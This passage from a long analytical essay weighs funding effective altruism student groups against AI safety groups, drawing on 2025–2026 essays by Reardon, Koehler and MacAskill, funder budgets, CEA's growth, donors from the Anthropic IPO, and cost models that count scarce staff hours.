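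- Well-behaved superintelligent AI will solve the other problems anyway. Clatterbuck replied that five years of progress before then is worth having, and that many problems need more than intelligence. Effective HIV drugs exist, for example, but political decisions can stop patients from getting them. AI could invent cheaper meat substitutes, but meat companies will use it too, and it might make factory farming more profitable.
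- Badly behaved AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. But if the chance of that is 10%, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. People don't usually conclude that the risk of nuclear war makes all other work pointless.
- AI will change the world so much that it is better to wait and make new plans afterwards. That could also be a reason to stop much of today's work on AI, which faces the same uncertainty. Meanwhile, fields that stop working lose their expertise.

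Some work in other fields could also help the transition to AGI go well. Better systems for detecting new pathogens would be useful if AI made bioweapons easier to build, and research on what animals feel could influence how AI systems treat them.

These are good replies to the claim that other causes become useless, but few funders need to believe anything so extreme. One commenter pointed out that AI work might be much more important even if other work kept all its value. Clatterbuck agreed that the essay didn't try to settle that. Another commenter suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck accepted that AI could remove much of the value of many projects, but rejected any general discount because AI would make some projects more valuable.

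In the earlier example of two student groups, the EA group matched the AI safety group's total of 24 only if the funder valued the EA group's work for other causes as highly as its work on AI safety. If AI cut the value of that other work by 70%, the EA group's total would fall to 15.6.

Clatterbuck's point about near-term gains also supports some spending on other causes more than it supports recruiting students to work on them. A mosquito net lasts about three years, so one bought now will provide most of its protection before AGI arrives on all but the shortest timelines. A student who joins an EA group now and goes into global health may need three years just to find a job.

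## The 2025 case for keeping EA outreach: judgment and breadth

AI safety groups usually attract more students than EA groups and get them working slightly sooner. EA groups could still be the better use of money if their recruits choose better problems and change course when they should. But the difference would have to be large. In the hypothetical example of two student groups, the EA group matches the AI safety group only if a year of its recruits' work is worth twice as much as a year of work by the AI safety group's recruits.

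Three essays defended EA on these grounds in 2025. Matt Reardon, a former 80,000 Hours adviser, published the first in May. Koehler's followed in September and MacAskill's in October, both based on memos for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. CEA had surveyed the forum's participants in 2023. All three writers had spent years in EA, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent writers would be.

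### Reardon on means and ends

Reardon noticed that people who once called themselves effective altruists now described themselves only as working on AI safety. For many of them, he thought, AI safety had begun as a way to do the most good and was becoming the goal itself. Their organisations wanted talented staff and influence in government, so they talked less about morality and took on more conventional subjects, planning to later use that influence to reduce existential risk. Reardon compared them to an idealistic young politician who keeps compromising to stay in office and ends up as a loyal party member.

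One commenter described three ways this could go wrong. An organisation might go on gathering influence until it was too late to use it. It might hire experts who didn't share its purpose, and the staff who cared most might then leave. Or its staff might want to be admired, and people outside EA don't particularly admire anyone for reducing existential risk. The commenter guessed that the last of these was the most common.

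Reardon had little evidence of how often any of this happened. His opening story, about a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, is partly fictional. His most concrete example was a BlueDot course whose most accessible reading on AI risks covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning self-driving cars before the dangers he considered serious. He had met several people who had finished the course and seemed unaware of existential risk. A defender of BlueDot replied that the course now served a much wider audience than EA. Reardon couldn't tell from a few conversations how common the problem was among thousands of graduates, but BlueDot could easily find out by asking them.

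Another commenter blamed the funders, saying that a handful of them paid for nearly everything and cared more about AI safety than about moral reflection. Reardon thought organisations could be 20–30% more open about their motives without seriously risking their funding. If both were right, a funder could solve part of the problem just by telling its grantees that being more open wouldn't put their funding at serious risk.

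But Reardon didn't show that EA outreach would prevent this kind of drift. People from EA had founded many of the organisations that worried him, and their background hadn't stopped them from compromising. He wanted experienced people to keep asking whether their work was worth more than, say, preventing the suffering of farmed animals. Retreats and conferences for mid-career people would serve that purpose better than another introductory course for students.

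He also named 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI as the clearest example of the trend. Koehler, who runs its website, answered that the organisation had always needed a proxy for doing good, which used to be career changes and was now help with AGI. Her team wanted readers to learn how important AI was, take up EA habits of thought and improve their careers, and it accepted that trying to do all three would drive some readers away. Reardon wasn't convinced that even she could give the method and the conclusion equal prominence.

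### Koehler's premises

Koehler's own essay set out a fuller argument, and a funder can accept some of its premises without the others.

She first argued that work on AGI needs people who can think for themselves and change direction, because nobody yet knows what will help and faster progress would leave people with less guidance from institutions. She accepted that some areas, such as controlling the supply of AI chips, had become clearer. But other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, had only recently received much attention, and researchers were still working out what the problem was. Her claim seems right about people who set research agendas or run organisations. Those qualities matter less for an engineer who protects a model's weights from theft, and AI safety needs many people in jobs like that.

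Next, she argued that the effort needs a movement that reasons openly about morality. People may have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to AGI, and ordinary moral habits offer little help with such new questions. AI also attracts money, hype and power. Koehler thought a moral community could help its members resist these temptations by rewarding them for doing the right thing.

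FTX is an awkward example for this premise, because Bankman-Fried talked about morality constantly and many people in EA trusted him partly for that reason. In a follow-up essay, Reardon (2026) called FTX's display of the EA logo a brazen case of using a good cause to excuse bad conduct. Explicit moral reasoning may help people with unfamiliar questions without making them more honest, so a funder who wants people to resist temptation will also need the governance reforms that members asked for after FTX.

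Koehler's last premise was that EA provides both qualities better than the available alternatives. She compared it with three of them, though she warned that she didn't know them deeply. Two of these were the rationalists, a community devoted to improving human reasoning, and the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages professionals to move into work with more social value.

| | Prepares people for new problems | Explicitly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focused on AGI |
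|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists | Yes | Less than EA, because they focus on reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety community outside EA and rationalism | Doubtful | Probably not | No | Yes |
| School for Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

EA wouldn't score perfectly either, since it isn't focused on AGI, and Koehler agreed that a new movement built for the purpose might be better in theory. But she thought a new movement would probably fail, and would take a while even if it succeeded.

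Her evidence for EA's own qualities was mostly that its members had produced unusual ideas, such as concern for invertebrates, and had started many different kinds of projects. That suggests some members think independently, but it doesn't show whether they learned to do so from EA or already did when they joined.

She also acknowledged that AI safety organisations could try to add EA's qualities to their own community, and called that a reasonable strategy. If it worked, a funder could get much of what she wanted without paying for separate EA groups.

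### MacAskill's neglected questions

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, gave EA a more specific job. He rejected both the view that EA had served its purpose by discovering AI risk and the view that it should return to global health, animals and effective giving. He wanted EA to help the world through the whole transition to AGI. Besides the risk of losing control of AI, that would include:

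- how AI systems should behave, and whether their own welfare matters;
- how to stop a few people from using AI to take power;
- how AI could damage or improve public reasoning;
- who should govern space and its resources.

MacAskill thought these areas together were at least as important as technical alignment and biosecurity, and far more neglected. Technical AI safety had MATS and other fellowships, and some employers paid new researchers about $1 million a year including shares, but there were almost no training programmes for people studying the rights of AI systems. He expected the work to suit people in EA because it benefits from people who follow arguments to strange conclusions, care about everyone affected and accept personal sacrifices.

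He suggested that at least 30% of EA's teaching material should cover causes outside its usual list, and that about 15% of its members should work on those causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He also thought that about half of EA's online discussion could be about the transition to AGI. A commenter who agreed with much of this didn't want AI to take up more than 50–60% of the discussion, arguing that a wide range of causes shows newcomers that EA's principles really allow disagreement.

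The argument could matter a lot in the hypothetical comparison of student groups. The EA group would match the AI safety group if just one of its three additional recruits went into a neglected area where a year's work is worth four times as much as usual.

Two things could prevent that. First, most of the jobs don't exist yet, and MacAskill expected most interested people to work in other careers until they could switch. Second, a funder who thinks AI is very likely to take control from humans has less reason to care how humans would govern space. MacAskill accepted this, but he knew people who worried more than he did about a takeover and still thought the other questions were important.

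His essay is also a weaker argument for recruiting more people than it may seem. He compared EA to a simple economic model:

$$V = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *V* is the good EA does, *K* is its money, *L* is its people's labour, *A* is its culture and knowledge, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much money matters relative to labour. If money and labour both double, *V* doubles, and a 10% improvement in *A* then does twice as much good as before. MacAskill expected money and labour to grow quickly, so he thought improving EA's culture had become more valuable than adding members. This conclusion would not hold if culture became much harder to improve as a movement grows, which may well happen. He still wanted EA to grow, but his model supports funding better discussion and research ahead of more introductory courses.

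### Who does the best work in AI safety?

MacAskill's last reason was that people who think like EAs do more good even within ordinary AI safety. He said he couldn't share many of his examples because they were sensitive, so he quoted a comment by Caleb Parikh on Koehler's essay. Parikh was one of the managers who had narrowed the EA Infrastructure Fund's scope in 2023.

Parikh thought that almost all the people making the most valuable contributions to a good outcome from AGI held values typical of EA. The comment named 13 influential people who had written on the EA Forum and seemed at least close to EA:

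- Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind;
- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic;
- Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research;
- Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR;
- Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI;
- Oliver Habryka, Jaime Sevilla, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and the researcher known as Davidad.

Eli Rose, a funder, supported the claim. When Rose joined Open Philanthropy's work on this in 2020, few people had concrete plans for reducing AI risk, and EA seemed necessary to get anyone thinking about the problem. The field was much larger by 2025, but Rose thought people from EA were still achieving more per person than others, for example by starting useful new lines of research. Rose expected this to last at least for the medium term.

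Rose's claim compares individuals, which makes it the right kind of claim for a funder. Open Philanthropy funded both types of outreach and could see many people's work. But Rose gave no figures, and Open Philanthropy had also helped decide whose projects went ahead.

A more basic problem is that the criteria for Parikh's list excluded anyone who hadn't posted on the EA Forum, however good their work. Parikh admitted to knowing a lot of EAs, didn't put everyone named in the very top tier, and said that some people in EA were making AI risk considerably worse.

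Commenters questioned what the list measured. titotal pointed out that the people building the most advanced models have the most influence over AGI, and that Sam Altman doesn't represent EA. Parikh had meant people whose influence was good, which answers that objection but makes the claim depend more on Parikh's judgement. David T argued that this judgement was the problem. EA organisations tell people which kinds of AI safety work are best, steer them into it and fund it, so it's unsurprising that people from EA work there. Researchers who study cultural bias in AI or AI's effects on jobs mostly have no link to EA, but EA doesn't count their work as top-tier.

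Parikh also included people who didn't call themselves EAs, because the claim was about values such as altruism, ambition and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously. This matters for people like Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, well before EA existed, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. EA outreach can't have brought him into the field. The more often people hold these values before they encounter EA, the more reason funders have to look for the values directly.

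Even an unbiased list of leaders would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people entered the field by each route. The numbers below are invented.

| Year of entry | Entrants (EA / other) | Later leaders (EA / other) | Chance of becoming a leader (EA / other) | EA share of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 200 / 50 | 8 / 2 | 4% / 4% | 80% |
| 2024 | 300 / 1,200 | 12 / 24 | 4% / 2% | 33% |

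EA supplies most of the leaders in the 2016 group, although its members are no more likely to succeed than the others. In the 2024 group, its members are twice as likely to succeed, but EA supplies only a third of the leaders. Parikh's list resembles the last column, but a funder needs the column before it.

The list also mostly describes people who entered the field years ago. In 2015, working on AI safety often meant modest pay, and it meant accepting an argument that most researchers found odd. People willing to do that were probably unusual in other ways. Parikh conceded that EA might since have lost its ability to attract them. If EA got its advantage this way, EA should be most useful today in areas that still look odd, such as the welfare of AI systems. That fits MacAskill's argument for neglected causes better than his argument about ordinary AI safety.

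One participant at the 2025 forum thought that many of the people in AI safety who seemed most promising had come through EA, and that this had stayed true for a long time, although events could have proved it wrong. Another replied that this depended on what one thought of people from outside EA working at AI companies, particularly Anthropic. Noah Birnbaum suggested that years spent in EA before moving into AI safety are some evidence that a person isn't there for status or power. That evidence gets weaker as EA becomes a known way into well-paid jobs.

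### Breadth of topics and breadth of people

EA can broaden AI safety by raising questions that others ignore, but it can also narrow the field if the people raising them have read the same writers and depend on the same donors.

Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It also reported that a small circle of donors linked to EA paid for much of the field's training, including MATS and ARENA. Researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another in London or the San Francisco area. They post much of their work on LessWrong, and newcomers must win the trust of existing members to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

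The article gave examples of how this can affect research. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, ignored mainstream conferences and rediscovered existing methods. Other researchers warned that studies of AI systems scheming against their makers came mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon, and that the studies could repeat the mistakes of people who overinterpreted apes' use of language.

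Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the ideas spread through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), this work also identified the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and the danger of everyone thinking alike. The 2026 paper proposes requiring researchers to publish their methods and the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check them.

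In a comment on Koehler's essay, David Manheim added that he thought belonging to one community of friends had made people less willing to fight over what to do or to oppose the AI companies.

EA's questions are still useful, and a close network has advantages. Shlegeris told MacAskill that sharing intellectual ground with other safety researchers made it easier to work with them, and people who know each other can exchange results without waiting months for a conference. But a funder who wants a wider range of views can't get it only by funding more EA groups. AI safety fellowships wouldn't automatically provide it either, because the same donors fund them and many of the mentors know one another. Recruiting through universities' existing computer science, law and economics departments would probably do more to widen the range.

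### Do EA groups still leave the question open?

The case for EA's judgement depends on EA groups teaching people to work out for themselves what does the most good. Besceli, the former EA Infrastructure Fund manager who criticised CEA's response to FTX, doubts that they do. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (Besceli, 2026) argued that groups often lead people towards answers the organisers have already chosen.

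The argument draws on Besceli's experience managing CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021. The grants pay for professional EA groups in cities and countries. CEA decided whether to give a group more money based mainly on which members had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. Organisers also advised members on their careers, so an organiser's funding could depend on what a member decided. Besceli compared this to being a school careers adviser whose job depends on sending students into particular professions.

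Besceli thought the effect went beyond advice. People who accept EA's principles but not its usual conclusions feel less welcome and look like weaker candidates for opportunities, so they drift away. When a group tries to grow, this happens faster, because people who already agree are easier to recruit. Besceli recommended that anyone whose real aim is to get people into AI safety recruit for it openly.

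That advice matters to funders choosing between the two kinds of outreach, because if an EA group steers its members to AI safety anyway, its funder pays for a slower route into AI safety and gets little of the independent judgement that was supposed to justify the slower route.

Newcomers may notice the steering too. *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* calls it a "bait and switch" when people join expecting an even comparison of causes and then find that most of the money and opportunities are in AI and biosecurity. It proposes that introductory courses show participants how the funding is divided, which would cost almost nothing.

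Besceli admitted it was hard to tell what effect the old grant rules had, and didn't know how common such rules still were. CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* says that EA Funds, now part of CEA, is taking over evaluating these grants in 2026. Most student organisers are now volunteers with small expense grants, so they probably face less pressure than paid city organisers. CEA's targets for its ten leading universities do count completed courses and highly engaged members, but Besceli considered measuring engagement less harmful than measuring career changes.

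The critique drew more than a dozen replies. Tristan Katz thought EA had always meant acting on answers as well as looking for them. Katz argued that a science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and encourage students to become climate scientists, while still teaching them to question evidence. Another commenter asked whether EA's answers were as certain as a teacher's. Katz conceded that they weren't and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison.

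Jessica McCurdy, who now leads CEA's work on growth, replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it. She thought CEA needed to measure action despite the risk of distorting it, and asked people to send evidence of harm. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* explains that the organisation had prioritised growth so heavily because it saw growth as a way to reverse a decline after FTX that might have ended EA.

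Richard Ngo, by contrast, thought Besceli had missed the risk that the rest of EA would end up mainly as a source of recruits for Anthropic. Elmore had made a similar complaint the year before. Ngo saw this risk as another reason not to judge student groups by their members' jobs.

The 2024 EA Survey provides some evidence against the strongest version of the critique, that groups reliably lead everyone to one answer. If they did, nearly all committed members would give that answer, yet highly engaged respondents put well under half of an imagined budget into longtermist causes. They gave those causes a larger share than less engaged respondents did, but the survey can't show whether that was because groups steered them.

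Reardon faced a related objection when he announced a new project in 2026 to revive in-person EA groups. He wanted people who believed in EA's tools more than in its conclusions. A researcher who didn't work on AI replied that such a community couldn't last if it also treated AI safety as the settled answer. The researcher added that people in their position gained less from EA's conferences and website than in 2022. Another commenter said half of a group's potential members now think AI is obviously the biggest issue and the other half think it's overhyped, which makes it hard to plan events for both. Reardon answered that an EA group should be where people form their views in the first place. He promised to judge people by how well they reasoned, not by whether they agreed with him.

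### Could AI safety courses teach the same habits?

An AI safety course could teach many of them. Participants could compare the dangers of losing control of AI and of a coup by people who control it, and explain what evidence would change their minds. They could estimate what one more person would add to each field. MacAskill was pleased that BlueDot had put AI-enabled coups on the reading list for its AGI strategy course, though he thought it could go a lot further.

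Such a course would leave out some of what EA offers. Participants would compare problems within AI, but probably wouldn't ask whether malaria or factory farming deserved their time more. That matters much more to a funder who supports several causes, or might change causes later, than to one who is confident about AI and wants people to choose well within it.

Organisers may also find this material hard to fit in. Jeyapragasan had found that teaching careful reasoning felt slightly unnatural in an AI safety group, and a security engineer who signed up to learn about protecting models may not want two weeks of moral philosophy. Short exercises based on decisions participants will face would probably lose fewer of them.

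A bigger doubt is whether teaching is what makes outreach work. A participant at the 2025 forum thought EA outreach mainly worked by attracting people who already liked such ideas and connecting them, and that newcomers picked up the concepts from that network. In the participant's view, lessons alone achieved little unless the person was already partly persuaded. Koehler thought her own work did more than select such people.

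If the participant was right, an extra session on EA concepts would change little, but an AI safety programme could still copy what works by selecting people for altruism and flexible thinking and keeping them in touch after the course. If Koehler was right, lessons would help, and EA groups' longer experience of teaching them would matter more.

If an AI safety course had more applicants for a reasoning module than places, it could test this at low cost by giving the module to half of them by lottery and the usual material to the rest. A year or two later, assessors who didn't know who had taken the module could judge how well participants explained their choice of work and whether they had changed their minds for good reasons. If the module made no difference, the advantage of EA recruits would probably come from who joins EA and whom they meet there.

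Testing Rose's claim requires a different kind of data. A researcher would record how each new person entered the field, include everyone who entered in the same year, and later ask judges from inside and outside EA to rate their work without knowing their backgrounds. If 4% of EA recruits and 2% of others became leaders, as in the invented 2024 group, a standard test would need about 1,100 people from each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Clay's collection of career histories covers just over 600 fellows in total, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

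MacAskill's claim would be easier to check, because moving into a neglected area is probably more common than becoming a leader. If 10% of EA recruits and 5% of others made such a move, a study would need about 430 people from each route to detect the difference. It should count only people who entered an area before large funders began paying for it, since later arrivals may have been drawn by the funding.

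Testing Besceli's criticism would require records from EA groups. A group could ask members when they join, after the course and a year later which problems they think are most important, and try to reach those who have left. A shift towards AI would prove little by itself, because it could come from either learning or steering. There would be stronger evidence of steering if groups that funders judged by career changes moved their members further towards the funders' preferred causes than similar groups without such targets did.

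## 2026: more money than grantmakers can place

The hypothetical comparison of two student groups divided each group's achievements by its cost in dollars, which made sense while money was scarce. By 2026, the largest funder of both kinds of outreach had more money than its staff could carefully give away. A funder in that position should worry less about a group's budget and more about whose time it takes up.

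### A billion dollars for AI

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million.

Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, described grantmakers' time as scarce and planned to hire about 70 people in 2026. Some of the candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some staff would help start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first.

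It seems to have risen anyway. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-year digest that relies partly on best guesses, gives these figures for five of the larger funders. The last column shows expected grants per staff member.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | AI safety staff | Expected 2026 grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
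| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

Together these funders expected to give $1.73 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone.

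Some applicants have already lost a way to apply for funding because of the staff shortage. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026. In a notice reproduced by Granted AI, it said that it wanted staff to spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves, and that it still expected its governance grants to grow. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. Its call for AI capacity-building proposals has stayed open, and it promises most decisions within about three months.

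Large sums are easiest to place when another organisation chooses the final recipients. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which researches global health charities. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), that was roughly as much as GiveWell expected to grant all year. It was also half of the $2 billion Coefficient Giving was on track to give away in 2026, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

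Some people doubt that grantmakers' time is the limit, because well-known organisations such as MATS and the AI evaluator METR could probably spend another $10 million each, and a funder wouldn't need months to investigate them. Coefficient Giving's staff reply that some grantees want money from other sources, some could use more money but not well enough to justify a grant, and others are waiting for someone to review their plans. The last reason implies that staff time is short, but the second suggests that good uses for the money are scarce too.

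### What each kind of outreach gets

The team at Coefficient Giving that funds capacity building for catastrophic risks gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says the team now focuses mostly on AI and that its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. The team's biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, CEA and 80,000 Hours.

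Bergal doesn't say how much of the $150 million went to EA outreach, but CEA's accounts give a rough idea. Even if Coefficient Giving had paid for all of the $21.8 million CEA spent in 2025, that would be less than 15% of the team's total. City groups and other EA projects would add to this, and a grant made in one year may pay for work in the next. Still, EA outreach probably received well under half of the money.

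Coefficient Giving also funds general outreach from a separate budget, its Effective Giving & Careers fund, which has made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million since 2022. *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that the fund has nearly three times as much money in 2026 as in earlier years because of extra contributions and unspent funds. If it had spent the $30 million evenly over four years, it would have a little over $20 million for 2026.

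Most of this work serves global health and development. The fund's grantees moved about $300 million to charities in 2025, and the fund estimates that each dollar it granted raised five or six dollars, after adjusting for quality and for donations people would have made anyway. Its careers grants have helped policy students at American universities, people seeking jobs in European governments and economics doctoral students. Some grantees also count how many people pledge a tenth of their income.

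This makes the bargain between Alice and Bob look less promising for EA groups. A donor like Bob, who cares about poverty or animals, now has much more to spend on outreach, but can spend it on careers programmes built for those causes instead. An AI safety funder who stops supporting EA groups therefore can't assume that donors like Bob will replace the money.

The fund isn't sure how much more it could use either. It asks what would run out first if its funding stayed at three times the old level, and suggests it could be skilled people, founders, or grantees' ability to absorb the money.

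### CEA's growth and its staff

In 2025, the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%. CEA says its spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that it took over during the year.

CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66, much faster than engagement. Thirteen of the new staff transferred from EA Funds or from the operations team of its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. Without them, the increase would have been 11 people, or 26%, close to the growth in engagement. Engagement per staff member may therefore have hardly changed. CEA still calls staffing and recruitment its biggest bottlenecks. It had hoped to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025, but ended the year with three.

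CEA set a lower growth target of 10–15% for 2026 so that it could prepare for faster expansion from 2027. Besceli's criticism of CEA's emphasis on growth also applies to that plan.

CEA is also trying to find other donors for EA, partly because it thinks depending on a single funder is risky. It merged with EA Funds in July 2025 for this purpose. The Animal Welfare Fund, which has a full-time chair, raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were in what CEA called maintenance mode until it could hire people to lead them. Donors had more reason to give to a fund that someone was actively running, though having a full-time chair may not explain all of the difference.

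### Donors from the AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) laments that the listing made many people in or near EA very rich. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

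Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI goes public too and donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. He said he had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

The new donors' early choices don't clearly favour either EA outreach or AI safety field-building. Anthropic's fund has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use, while the company will continue its safety research in-house. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign for farmed animals by the fundraising group FarmKind, whose backers also held informal dinners at AI companies. Donors claimed the campaign's first $250,000 of matching money in less than two days, and it raised $2.3 million. None of the new donors seems to have announced a large fund for EA groups or for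 AI safety student groups.

Many donors will probably rely on advisers. In September, Coefficient Giving announced that it had hired a managing director to expand its advice to major donors. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation behind LessWrong, has finished its first round. It lets donors defer to shared evaluators and split the cost of a grant. These services save donors time, but they recruit from the same small group of people who understand the field.

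Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to EA, so past EA outreach may have influenced what happens to tens of billions of dollars. Counting AI safety jobs would miss this benefit. But recruiting another AI safety donor is worth less when grantmakers can't keep up with existing ones. A new donor would be worth more to farmed animals, or to any other cause that still has good projects and too little money.

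The windfall also gives EA's critics something new to criticize. Olson reports that the White House has sharply criticized the movement, partly for its interest in animal welfare. Berger said the EA label carries "a lot of baggage", although Coefficient Giving still pays for much of EA's infrastructure.

The new money could also disappear quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and guessed that the true figure was higher. Chen suspected that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune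 funds Good Ventures, was also heavily exposed to AI.

A crash would therefore threaten both kinds of outreach. It would do the most damage to programmes with offices and salaries, and the least to volunteer-run groups that spend a few thousand dollars a year. A funder can reduce the risk by paying for several years in advance while it has the money.

### Counting hours as well as dollars

The earlier formula needs only a small change to include scarce time. Let *H* be the hours a programme takes from people who are hard to replace, and let *w* be the most a funder would pay to gain one more such hour. Then

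$$\text{AI-related value per dollar of full cost}=\frac{N \times s \times k \times v \times t}{C+wH}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI safety group costs $90,000 a year and an EA group costs $30,000. Each uses 1,000 hours of organisers' time, and the AI safety group does twice as much good. If that time is counted as free, the EA group is better value, because it does half as much good for a third of the money. If an hour is worth $30, the full costs are $120,000 and $60,000, and the groups do equal good per dollar. At $200 an hour, the costs are $290,000 and $230,000, and the AI safety group does almost 60% more good per dollar.

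Plentiful money therefore favours whichever kind of group achieves more per hour of people's time, even if it spends more. An AI safety group's office or computing budget becomes less of a disadvantage, but its need for nearly full-time organisers remains just as much of one, because their time is part of what is scarce.

A grantmaker's hour is worth much more than $200 by this measure. If each of the 11 people on Bergal's team worked 1,800 hours in 2025, the team gave away roughly $7,500 per hour. A $2,350 grant, CEA's average for a student group, would justify less than 20 minutes of a grantmaker's time at that rate, so it makes sense for Coefficient Giving to leave such grants to CEA and Kairos. Student groups of both kinds then use few of its hours, and saving grantmakers' time is little reason to prefer one kind over the other.

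The dollar value of an hour of work should also rise as each extra dollar does less good. Coefficient Giving halved its threshold for funding in 2026, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, so the last dollar it spends may do half as much good as before. If so, an hour of work that does the same good as before is worth twice as many dollars. The threshold comes from Coefficient Giving's work on global health, and the organization publishes no equivalent for AI.

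This weakens one objection to paying student organisers. A stipend could make a group about four times as expensive, but it also let organisers work longer hours, and some groups could not have run without one. When organisers are harder to find than money, a funder should be willing to pay more for their time. The damage to a group's reputation remains and could get worse. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) recalled the generous spending of 2022, when a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions tempted teenagers to game the application process. Checking applicants for that motive takes up more of the scarce hours.

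A commenter on Bergal's post suggested another way to turn money into organisers' time. Capable people may avoid starting outreach projects because they fear being out of work if the project fails. Funders could promise that, if it does, they will pay the founder $2,000 to $5,000 a month until he or she finds a job, for up to five years. If one founder in five drew $5,000 a month for six months, the promise would cost an average of $6,000 per founder.

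### Whose hours should go into outreach

In 2021 Bergal divided her time between grants for technical AI safety and grants for capacity building, and came to think the capacity-building team had several times as much impact as the technical team, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grants have improved a lot since then, but she still believes many of the people safety organisations are hiring could do more good by founding or helping to lead outreach programmes.

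Part of her evidence is a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on people's careers. Of the 329 respondents, 25% listed a university group among their top four influences, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed EA conferences. Only about 2% listed MATS, and about 2% listed the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, but both were very new, so the survey can't show which kind of outreach an additional organiser should work on.

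Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less sure how many researchers could make the switch, but he encouraged those who could to consider it seriously. He also thought it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood had done more for technical safety research, though people who advised against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be wrong.

### An organiser's choice

A second-year student who can spend ten hours a week on a group during a 30-week academic year could run an AI safety group or an EA group, and either would reach 50 people. As in the first comparison, the example assumes that 12% of the AI safety group's members take up AI safety work, that 40% of those do so because of the group, and that each works for five years before the critical decisions. For the EA group, the figures are 4%, 50% and four years.

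The 300 hours then produce 12 years of AI safety work in one case and 4 in the other. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation on campus | Years gained by running the AI safety group | Years gained by running the EA group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group exists | 12 | 4 |
| Neither exists, and the student must spend a third of the time learning about AI safety | 8 | 4 |
| The EA group would reach 80% of its members without the student, and there is no AI safety group | 12 | 0.8 |
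| The AI safety group would reach 80% of its members without the student, and there is no EA group | 2.4 | 4 |

The third row resembles the University of Pennsylvania after its AI safety group lapsed. The last row is closer to a university where the AI safety group is thriving and the EA group has closed. The student there does more for AI safety by reviving the EA group, even though an hour spent on an AI safety group usually produces three times as much as an hour spent on an EA group. The two choices are equally useful when the AI safety group would reach two-thirds of its members without the student's help.

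Counting other causes at full value, as in the first example, would double the EA figures. The EA group would then tie in the second row but still be behind in the first and third.

### When mentors are the limit

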